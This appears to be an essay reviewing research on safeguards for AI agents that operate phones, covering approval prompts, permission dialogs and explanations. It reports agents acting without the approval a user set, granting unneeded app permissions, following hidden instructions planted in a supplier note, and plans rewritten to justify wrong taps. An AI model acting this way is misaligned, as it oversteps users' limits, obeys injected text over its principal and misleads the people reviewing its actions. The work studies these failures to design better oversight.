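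On a real phone, the agent or the system must also recognise which steps are consequential, and fixed lists of triggers seem to do this badly. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards for phone agents on 150 harmful tasks, including some with hidden instructions and some in which an agent was liable to pick the wrong recipient. A gate with hand-written triggers intervened needlessly 46% of the time. The harm rate was 24.4% with this gate and 3.6% without it, which is puzzling because the gate is meant only to stop actions. The interruptions may have changed how the rest of each run went.

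Their own system uses a trained model to estimate the risk of each proposed tap from the screen and the user's request. Taps below a risk threshold go ahead. For the rest, another model decides whether the agent should ask the user, reconsider or give up. Needless interventions fell to 19% on the harmful tasks and 0.4% on 150 ordinary ones, which is promising for users who hate interruptions. The system was much better at choosing when to intervene, but it did not reduce harm. The harm rate was 4.4%, slightly above the unguarded agent's 3.6%. No people took part in the test, so it also can't show how users would answer the system's questions.

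The threshold comes from a method called conformal risk control. The user chooses a harm budget, α. The designers take n labelled steps that the model hasn't trained on and, for each possible threshold, count the harmful steps, H, that would have gone ahead. They then choose the highest threshold for which:

(H + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,999 labelled steps and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through at most 19 harmful ones. If future steps resemble the labelled ones, the expected share of steps that are both harmful and carried out is at most 1%.

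For an agent that rarely fails, a 1% budget offers no protection. If 1 step in 500 is harmful, the 1,999 labelled steps would contain about four harmful ones. Letting them all through gives 5/2,000, or 0.25%, which is within the budget, so the agent would never ask. With a 0.1% budget it would have to ask, but choosing the threshold would take at least 999 labelled steps, even if no harmful ones got through. The formula also counts ordering the wrong sandwich and sending a message to the wrong person as equally harmful, so a phone maker would need a separate, much smaller budget for severe errors.

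The best time to ask for approval also depends on whether the check is meant to save time or prevent harm. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on scheduling checks, checks along the way cut completion time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Early checks therefore prevent wasted work. On a phone, the step where a mistake would do the most harm, such as sending or paying, usually comes near the end, so a schedule that only minimises time may not include a check there. The researchers suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

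Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an assistant could share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time.

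The study covered only access to data, not actions such as buying or deleting. A system that correctly predicts a user's answer can also still make the wrong decision, because the participants often granted too much or too little access. A system that learned from the approvals in Yan's standing-rules group would learn to allow most overreach. It would save the user time but repeat their mistakes without giving them another chance to notice.

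### Prompts that state the consequence

Some actions look harmless unless the user knows what the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can see the problem only by connecting the file to the invoice rows that went into it.

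On a phone, the equivalent might be an agent asking for approval to send Anna a picture that turns out to be a screenshot of a private chat. The prompt would name the right person and a real picture, so even a careful reader would approve it.

The researchers designed a prompt that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and what that action would do in combination with earlier steps. In the invoice example, the user reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this statement. The prompt leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

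They tested it with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the two approval rates.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
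| The exact action, the restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 s |

People with more information approved fewer unsafe actions but also fewer safe ones, so some of the drop in unsafe approvals came from greater caution. Their d′ also rose, which suggests that they became better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from stating the consequence was uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

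A one-sentence consequence statement may also be too short to explain a long chain of events. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

The most detailed prompts would be excessive for small errands. The consequence prompt took about 17 seconds longer than a short description and led people to stop another 31% of unsafe actions. If 1 action in 500 is wrong and the user's time is worth $18 an hour, the extra time is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $137. That threshold rises to about $230 if each additional refusal of a safe action costs $1. The longer prompt would therefore be justified for a $400 ticket but not for a food order.

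The prompt also depends on a record of where each piece of content came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Phone agents often work from screenshots, which don't show where a copied paragraph or picture came from, so a phone maker would probably have to build the record into the operating system. Without a reliable record, the prompt could present a false consequence as certain, which could be worse than stating none.

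### Agents that ask when unsure

An agent could also ask only when it can't tell what the user wants or when something on the screen looks wrong. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing agents recognise such situations, using 622 screenshots collected from phones, computers, tablets and websites. Some screenshots were ordinary, and others showed a sensitive action, a technical problem, missing information or several reasonable choices. Existing models classified between 47% and 61% of the situations correctly.

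The researchers trained an agent to recognise these situations and ask about them, and it got 80% right. Overall, it took the correct step 73.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the best existing model, and it did almost as well as that model on ordinary screens. It took the correct step 94% of the time when the action was sensitive but only 48% when several choices were reasonable. The second situation is common on a phone, for instance when a user asks for toothpaste without naming a brand.

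In the test, a script answered the agent's questions. Real users may answer vaguely or tap the first option to save time. The test also used single screenshots instead of complete tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agent would interrupt someone over a week.

*Morae* (2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when the user's preference is unclear and presents the choices in an accessible form. In a study with 10 blind or low-vision participants, people made choices closer to their preferences and completed more tasks than with standard agents. These users have particular reason to want such pauses, since a live view of the screen may not help them much. But the study was small, and it concerned preferences more than the rare, serious errors that all users need to catch.

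Having the agent ask when it is unsure works well for vague requests but does little to prevent confident mistakes. If it misreads 6 a.m. as 6 p.m. and sees nothing odd on the screen, it has no reason to ask.

Payment handovers have a similar weakness, because the agent has to recognise when it has reached a sensitive screen. Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI agent* that developers usually train agents to finish tasks regardless of safety implications. Their method automatically generates requests that lead to sensitive screens, so that engineers can teach agents to recognise those screens and hand over. In their trials, an ordinary agent changed sensitive data without stopping. The method may help agents hand over at the right moment, but they did not test whether people then notice a wrong total or address.

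### Confirmations in words and confirmations the system enforces

All of these designs depend on the agent actually stopping. If a user writes "ask me before you send anything", the request becomes part of the text the model processes. The model may lose track of it, treat it as irrelevant, or follow a hidden instruction that contradicts it. Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent was a safeguard of this kind.

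With an enforced confirmation, by contrast, the model can only propose an action. A separate program holds the action until the user answers, and nothing the model writes can release it. The user may still approve the wrong action.

Users can't always tell which kind of control they have. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. None of them controlled a phone, but the settings resemble those on phones. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the technical record listed the action as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool completely.

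A draft is harmless, and asking for one arguably implies permission to create it. But the same reasoning could also cover sending a message or deleting something. A user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that the agent hasn't acted if it hasn't asked.

The other products also tended to ask either very often or not at all. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers couldn't grant approval in advance. In agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Companies may have changed these settings since.

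Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers. Twelve enforced permissions without relying on an AI model's judgement, and twelve were designed to spare users from writing detailed rules. Eleven expressed their rules in a precise formal language, which helps a program apply them consistently. No system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, although users are unlikely to choose the right rules at first.

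Hossain and colleagues ran two small AI agents on tasks that contained attacks, with and without their monitor as a gate. The gate blocked any action that the monitor classified as a violation or couldn't assess. The agents proposed the same number of unsafe actions either way, but with the gate, the number they carried out fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the gate.

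These results required no human attention, so enforcement is especially valuable for errors that users overlook. But a system can enforce a rule only if it detects that the rule applies. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%.

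Those tools have names and descriptions, but a phone-controlling agent acts through taps, and the same kind of tap can save a draft or send it. Enforcement should be easiest where the phone or a payment company already controls the step, as with a fingerprint check on a purchase. For a "Send" button inside a messaging app, the system must first interpret the screen, and it can make the same mistakes as the agent.

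The system must also ensure that the agent takes only the action the user saw. If a ride costs $38 on the approval card and $61 by the time the agent taps "Book", the approval should lapse. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact details the user reviewed and checks again if they change.

### When the agent answers the phone's own prompts

Phones already enforce some permissions. An app can't use the microphone or read the contact list until someone taps "Allow" in a system dialog. This protects the owner only if the owner is the one who taps. An agent that encounters this dialog during a task may tap "Allow" just to continue.

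*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports how four AI models responded to imitation Android permission dialogs inserted into 67 tasks across five apps. Some requests were necessary for the task, such as a clock app's request to send notifications so that an alarm would work. Others were unnecessary, such as the clock app's request to use the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Depending on the model, the agents granted between 26% and 69% of the unnecessary requests.

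The agents' decisions depended heavily on which app a request appeared to come from. During a calendar task, they granted a request in 26 of 32 trials when it appeared to come from the calendar. They granted none when the request was identical except for the app's name, which was changed to PiMusic, a music player. Refusing a music player during a calendar task is sensible, but it is worrying that the agents so readily accepted the same request from the calendar.

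The task had a similar effect. In another test, the calendar app asked for access to the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The agents granted this in 6 of 41 trials while working on a music task and in 43 of 56 while working on a calendar task. They seem to have given more weight to whether the app fitted the task than to whether the stated reason made sense.

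Written instructions reduced unnecessary permission grants, but often reduced necessary ones too. When the agents were told to work through whether each permission was strictly necessary, unnecessary grants fell to between 0% and 1.5%, but the agents also refused many permissions that the task needed. Gemini 3 Flash went from granting all the necessary requests to granting 32% of them. A gentler reminder cut its unnecessary grants from 69% to 23% and preserved 94% of the necessary ones, but the same reminder made GPT-5 refuse most of the necessary requests.

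Newer models may judge these requests better, and real dialogs may appear at different moments from the ones the researchers inserted. Even so, a wrongly granted permission can do harm long after the task is done. Setting an alarm takes a minute, but the clock app keeps its microphone access until someone withdraws it, and the owner may never have seen the dialog. The researchers suggest that the agent carry out the task while a separate layer handles permissions, approving only well-tested, low-risk requests and sending the rest to the owner. They haven't tested this arrangement. It would add prompts, but a request for lasting microphone access deserves the owner's attention more than most confirmations in an ordinary task.

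## Whether explanations help users catch errors

When the phone holds an action for approval, the user still has to recognise whether it is wrong. An explanation from the agent might help, but language models can easily describe a plan or justify a choice just as fluently when the action is wrong. Explanations that make every action sound sensible could leave users worse at telling right actions from wrong ones.

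### What each kind of explanation can reveal

An agent can explain itself before, during or after a task, and each kind of explanation can expose different errors.

| Explanation | Error it could reveal | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan shown beforehand | A misread request, such as a flight on Friday instead of Thursday | A wrong tap while carrying out a correct plan |
| Running account of steps | A detour through the wrong conversation | A failed tap that the agent takes for a success |
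| Stated reason for an action | A false assumption, such as the wrong home city | A tap that doesn't match the reason |
| Confidence figure | A guess between two contacts called Anna | A confident misreading of 6 a.m. as 6 p.m. |
| Summary afterwards | A wrong item or total, while the user can still cancel | Any error the agent overlooked |

Researchers have seen several of these misses in agents that operate screens. *MobiFlow* (2026) describes phone agents that tapped something, failed to open the next page and carried on as if it had opened. A running account from such an agent would describe a page that never appeared. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) includes cases where an agent chose the right target but tapped in the wrong place. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that the screen can also change while the agent works out its next step, so an action can be out of date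 when the agent takes it.

A stated reason is better at exposing a false assumption. In an example from *MobileWorld* (2025), a phone agent had to look up the driving distance from the user's hometown to Tianjin, and it entered Shanghai as the hometown without asking. A user who read "starting from your hometown, Shanghai" would probably notice the mistake at once.

An explanation calibrates reliance only if it reduces approvals of wrong actions more than approvals of right ones. Suppose it cuts approvals of wrong actions from 40% to 30%, but also cuts approvals of right ones from 94% to 84%. The user has become more cautious but no better at spotting errors, and d′, which measures how well they tell wrong actions from right ones, has fallen from 1.8 to 1.5. If approvals of both kinds rise, the explanation may be persuading the user whether or not the action is right.

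Under the earlier rule, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. An explanation could help by making a check quicker, which lowers c, or by making errors easier to spot, which raises d. A persuasive explanation lowers the user's estimate of p, the chance that the action is wrong, without changing c, d or the actual chance of error.

### Early experiments with AI advice

By 2020, many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much better, even an explanation with no useful information will improve people's scores if it makes them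 agree with the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for the logic questions.

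People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this problem was smaller when the display highlighted evidence for both possible verdicts, perhaps because people then considered the alternative. Showing the opposing evidence only when the AI had low confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

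Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept the AI's advice, for example by having them answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to like and trust the designs less when they performed better with them. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the prompting least.

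A phone could use cognitive forcing by having the user enter the time they need the car before it shows the agent's booking. This would work better for phone errands than for many other decisions, because the user usually knows the answer and the phone could automatically compare it with the booking. The extra step would be reasonable before buying a $400 flight but irritating before ordering a sandwich, especially since the user has already told the agent what they want.

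The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that early results were disappointing because people have little reason to read an explanation when it takes as much effort as solving the problem. In the mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write a plausible case for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people who can't check the answer themselves. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates saw difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

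The figures for wrong answers and d′ in this table follow from the accuracy rates in the paper.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

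The full reasoning helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones at least as well as arguments on both sides did, as measured by d′, so the results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments on both sides helped. The full reasoning mainly made people accept more right answers, while the arguments on both sides were the only display that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Phone users already approve most right actions, so a display that reduces acceptance of wrong ones would help them more. However, acceptance of wrong answers fell only from 53% to 47%, which could be due to chance.

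Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which also used LSAT questions. Participants were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% of the time when they also saw an explanation from a language model. With explanations, they agreed with the AI more often when it was right and recovered from more of its mistakes, though still fewer than half.

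One likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems their participants couldn't check. In phone errands, some claims are easy to check and others aren't. A passenger can compare "pickup at 6 p.m." with their own plans, but would have to search again to check "this was the cheapest fare."

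Links to sources might help with claims of the second kind. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some studies found that explanations with links reduced over-reliance, although few people opened the links. Visible contradictions may be more useful. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes research in which people were more sensitive to the consistency of a model's answers than to their correctness. On a phone, a prompt could therefore show the user's words, "a car at 6 a.m.", directly above the booking, "6:00 p.m.".

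### Plausible plans

Gemini and Muse can show the user a plan before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 participants judged such plans for six everyday tasks. An assistant based on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, wrote a plan for each task and then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. The researchers chose three tasks for which the plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

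Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could only watch, alongside how often the assistant then succeeded.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
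| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set weekday alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so reading a plan hardly helped them tell whether it was flawed. He et al. suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

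People weren't always as careless as this suggests. Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable because it usually worked. The currency plan had a technical flaw, since it put both exchanges into one step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The tutorial explained this rule, but the plan would still look complete to most readers because it covered both exchanges.

The trip to Japan shows a more basic limit, because nobody could have seen the error in the plan. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all the groups, 235 of 717 runs with a correct plan produced a wrong result. In about half of these, the assistant chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail, which on a phone might be a date or an address.

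Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Among people who couldn't correct individual actions, editing raised success on the currency task from 0% to 10% but lowered it on the alarm task from 95% to 75%, because some people made a good plan worse. Checking each action helped more on the Japan trip task, raising success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. Neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate overall, and both increased their workload and lowered their confidence.

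A modern phone agent will write better plans and follow them more reliably. That should make flawed plans rarer, but it won't make them easier to recognise. A user who has approved a plan may also feel they have already done the checking. For the Japan trip, the useful check was of the itinerary itself, after the assistant chose it and before it booked anything.

### Records of an agent's steps

A record of what the agent did could reveal errors that a plan can't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser on a computer. Magentic-UI lists each action with a written description, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

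In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and often missed small errors that changed the result. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant added two side dishes to a pizza order and believed a log that listed three added items, but the agent had put only two in the cart.

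The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the task required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
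| Text with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The flowchart focused most on the agent's process and was the least effective at exposing errors. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow reasonable steps and still get the wrong answer, for example by opening the right shop, searching for the right product and picking the wrong size. The comparison between summaries is only suggestive, because each came with different tasks and participants spent longest on the one that worked best.

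For the third study, the researchers added linked requirements, assumptions and highlights to the full record. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half of each set were wrong. They could also check the answers on the web.

Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the new display and the ordinary record. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record.

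The new display also made people more confident when they missed an error. Their average confidence in these cases was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The researchers suspect that the green check marks next to the requirements contributed. These marks reflected the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the agent was mistaken about having met it.

Each study had only 12 people, so these numbers are imprecise. The tasks also required research across several web pages, while a phone order usually has far fewer details to check. A short list of assumptions, such as "Assumed: medium size, standard delivery", should still work well on a phone. A full record of steps should work poorly, because checking an answer took nearly four minutes even on a large screen, and hardly anyone would spend that long checking a food order.

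Some people would skip the check even if the system made them pause for it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had briefly used a system that drafts literature reviews and stops at mandatory checkpoints. About 35% said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

### When the reason and the tap differ

Even a user who reads the agent's reasoning carefully can be misled if the agent then does something else. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues measured how often an agent's reasoning and actions disagree, using six openly available models and three collections of recorded phone tasks. They counted two kinds of mismatch. In an execution gap, the reasoning points to the right action but the agent takes a wrong one. In a reasoning gap, the agent takes the right action after its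 reasoning points to a different one.

Execution gaps, in which the agent reasons correctly but takes the wrong action, occurred in 2% to 22% of steps, depending on the model and the tasks. Reasoning gaps, in which the action is correct but the reasoning is wrong, occurred in 2% to 11%. Execution gaps are more dangerous for users who rely on the reasoning, because they may approve a step whose reasoning is sound, and the agent then taps the wrong thing. A reasoning gap could lead them to stop a correct action.

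These rates are approximate, because another AI model judged which action the reasoning implied. For the model and tasks with the 22% gap, its judgments matched human annotators' only 79% of the time, so much of that gap could be measurement error. Larger models had smaller gaps, but Dong and colleagues report execution gaps above 10% even in the largest model they tested.

In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 10,000 steps by one of the models in the earlier study. They looked for any disagreement between the model's reasoning and its action, whether or not either was right.

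| | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the reasoning | 5,531 | 1,976 | 73.7% |
| Action didn't match the reasoning | 456 | 2,037 | 18.3% |

A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action is a strong warning sign. In a sample of 108 mismatches, 61% involved the wrong kind of action, such as typing instead of tapping, and 37% involved the wrong target. But in nearly half of the wrong steps, the action matched the reasoning and the reasoning was wrong.

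Software is better suited than the user to look for mismatches. If it flagged every mismatch in this data, it would catch 51% of the wrong steps, and 82% of the steps it flagged would be wrong. But it would flag a quarter of all steps, which is too many to interrupt the user each time. The agent could instead recheck the screen and reconsider, and ask the user only if the mismatch remained before a payment or message. Software would also make some mistakes in detecting mismatches, as the method Qu and colleagues used was right about 90% of the time on a balanced test set.

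Newer training reduces mismatches between an agent's stated plan and its actions. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model whose actions matched its stated plan in 83.7% of the steps that could be judged. In one error, it said it would tap a visible "+" button but launched an app instead. The researchers changed the training so that a wrong action no longer counted against a correct plan and the model learned which action should have followed. The match rate rose to 89.7%, and the model completed 80 of 116 phone tasks, up from 70.

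A closer match between an agent's stated thought and its action doesn't guarantee a better action. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent when the two match. Cai and colleagues warn that an agent can earn this reward by changing its plan to justify a wrong action. That would be worse for users than an open mismatch, because the error would remain but the mismatch would no longer warn them of it. In a small test of their method, the stated plan was correct in only 18 of 24 difficult steps on which the retrained model did what it had stated.

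These three measurements use different definitions, so the results don't form a trend. They also come from smaller models than those in the leading commercial agents. Even a 5.5% execution gap per step, the lowest rate on one of the three collections, would produce at least one such error in 43% of ten-step errands if the errors were independent. A product with that record would hardly be usable, so commercial agents presumably do much better. But their makers haven't published the figure, and a user who reads a sensible reason can't tell whether the tap matched it.

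### A wrong delivery address

Suppose a user moved house in the spring and asks the agent to reorder a $60 pair of running shoes. The agent selects the old address, and the phone asks for approval. One possible prompt gives a fluent reason:

"I've chosen 14 Mill Road because most of your orders have gone there and it qualifies for free next-day delivery. Shall I place the order?"

Everything in this prompt may be true. It even includes the wrong address, but in the middle of an argument for using it, and a user in a hurry may notice only that the agent seems to have thought about delivery. Another prompt puts the two addresses side by side:

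| Last order | This order |
|---|---|
| 82 Station Street | **14 Mill Road** |

The second prompt gives no reason, but it shows the user exactly what has changed. Most people can tell immediately whether they intended the change.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 1 order in 500 has a wrong address and the shoes would be lost. If the fluent prompt takes ten seconds to read and catches 30% of wrong addresses, reading it saves an average of 3.6 cents and costs 5 cents of the user's time at $18 an hour. If the side-by-side prompt takes three seconds and catches 80%, reading it saves 9.6 cents and costs 1.5 cents. The side-by-side prompt would be worth reading even if it caught only 30%, because it is so much quicker to read.

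The comparison helps only if the addresses are accurate. If the agent's account lists Station Street but its tap selected Mill Road, a prompt based on that account will show the right address even though the order is going to the wrong one. The phone should therefore take both addresses from the app. *Coati* (2026) describes a phone agent that uses a similar approach. Software on the device records what changed on the screen around each tap and keeps the last result screen of every app used in the task, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

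The side-by-side prompt can also miss errors. If last month's order went to Mill Road by mistake too, the two addresses will match and nothing will stand out. The prompt also can't reveal that shoes are the wrong size unless the designers include size in the comparison. But if they include every detail, the user has to read a long list again. A sensible compromise would be to always show the address, date and total, and highlight anything that differs from the request or previous orders.

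A short explanation could still be useful, particularly when something in the booking surprises the user. Someone who sees an unfamiliar pickup point might want to know that the usual entrance is closed. But the explanation should come after the facts, so that the user judges the booking before reading the agent's reasons for it.

### Are confidence figures accurate enough?

A confidence figure is the shortest explanation an agent can give, and it could direct the user's attention to the few actions that need it. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did about as well as people who also got explanations.

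Other results are less encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that when people saw the AI's probabilities, they agreed with its right answers less often (55.0% instead of 62.5%) and recovered from its wrong ones more often (35.0% instead of 27.5%). Both rates changed by 7.5 points, so people seem to have trusted the AI less in general without learning when to distrust it, and their accuracy hardly changed. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

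The confidence figures may also be wrong. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that language models are often overconfident, particularly on specialised tasks. Recent models' figures are more accurate on average, but in tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that the models had not consistently improved at telling their own successes from their failures.

For a phone agent, it matters more that confidence scores distinguish wrong actions from right ones than that they are accurate on average. An agent that gets 1 action in 500 wrong could report 99.8% confidence every time. That figure would be accurate on average but wouldn't help the user decide what to check.

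A figure that separated risky actions from safe ones could help a great deal. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, gets two wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. If the marked actions include 60% of the errors on average, about 6% of the marked actions are wrong, compared with 1 in 1,225 of the rest. The ten-second check described earlier, which catches 60% of errors, is then worthwhile for a marked action if an error would cost more than $1.39, and for an unmarked one if an error would cost more than about $102. Without the marks, the threshold would be $42 for every action.

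The phone could get this benefit by using the percentage to decide when to ask the user, and telling them what is unclear, for example "Two contacts are called Anna". It wouldn't need to show the percentage. Few people would treat 99.9% and 94% very differently, although the second means 60 times as many errors.

The confidence figure would have to cover the tap as well as the reasoning, because an agent can be rightly confident that it should select Station Street and still tap Mill Road. Confident mistakes would also remain. In the example, 40% of the errors are among the 980 actions that the agent didn't mark as doubtful, so a user who checks only the marked ones would miss them all. A $400 ticket would be worth checking even if the agent was confident.
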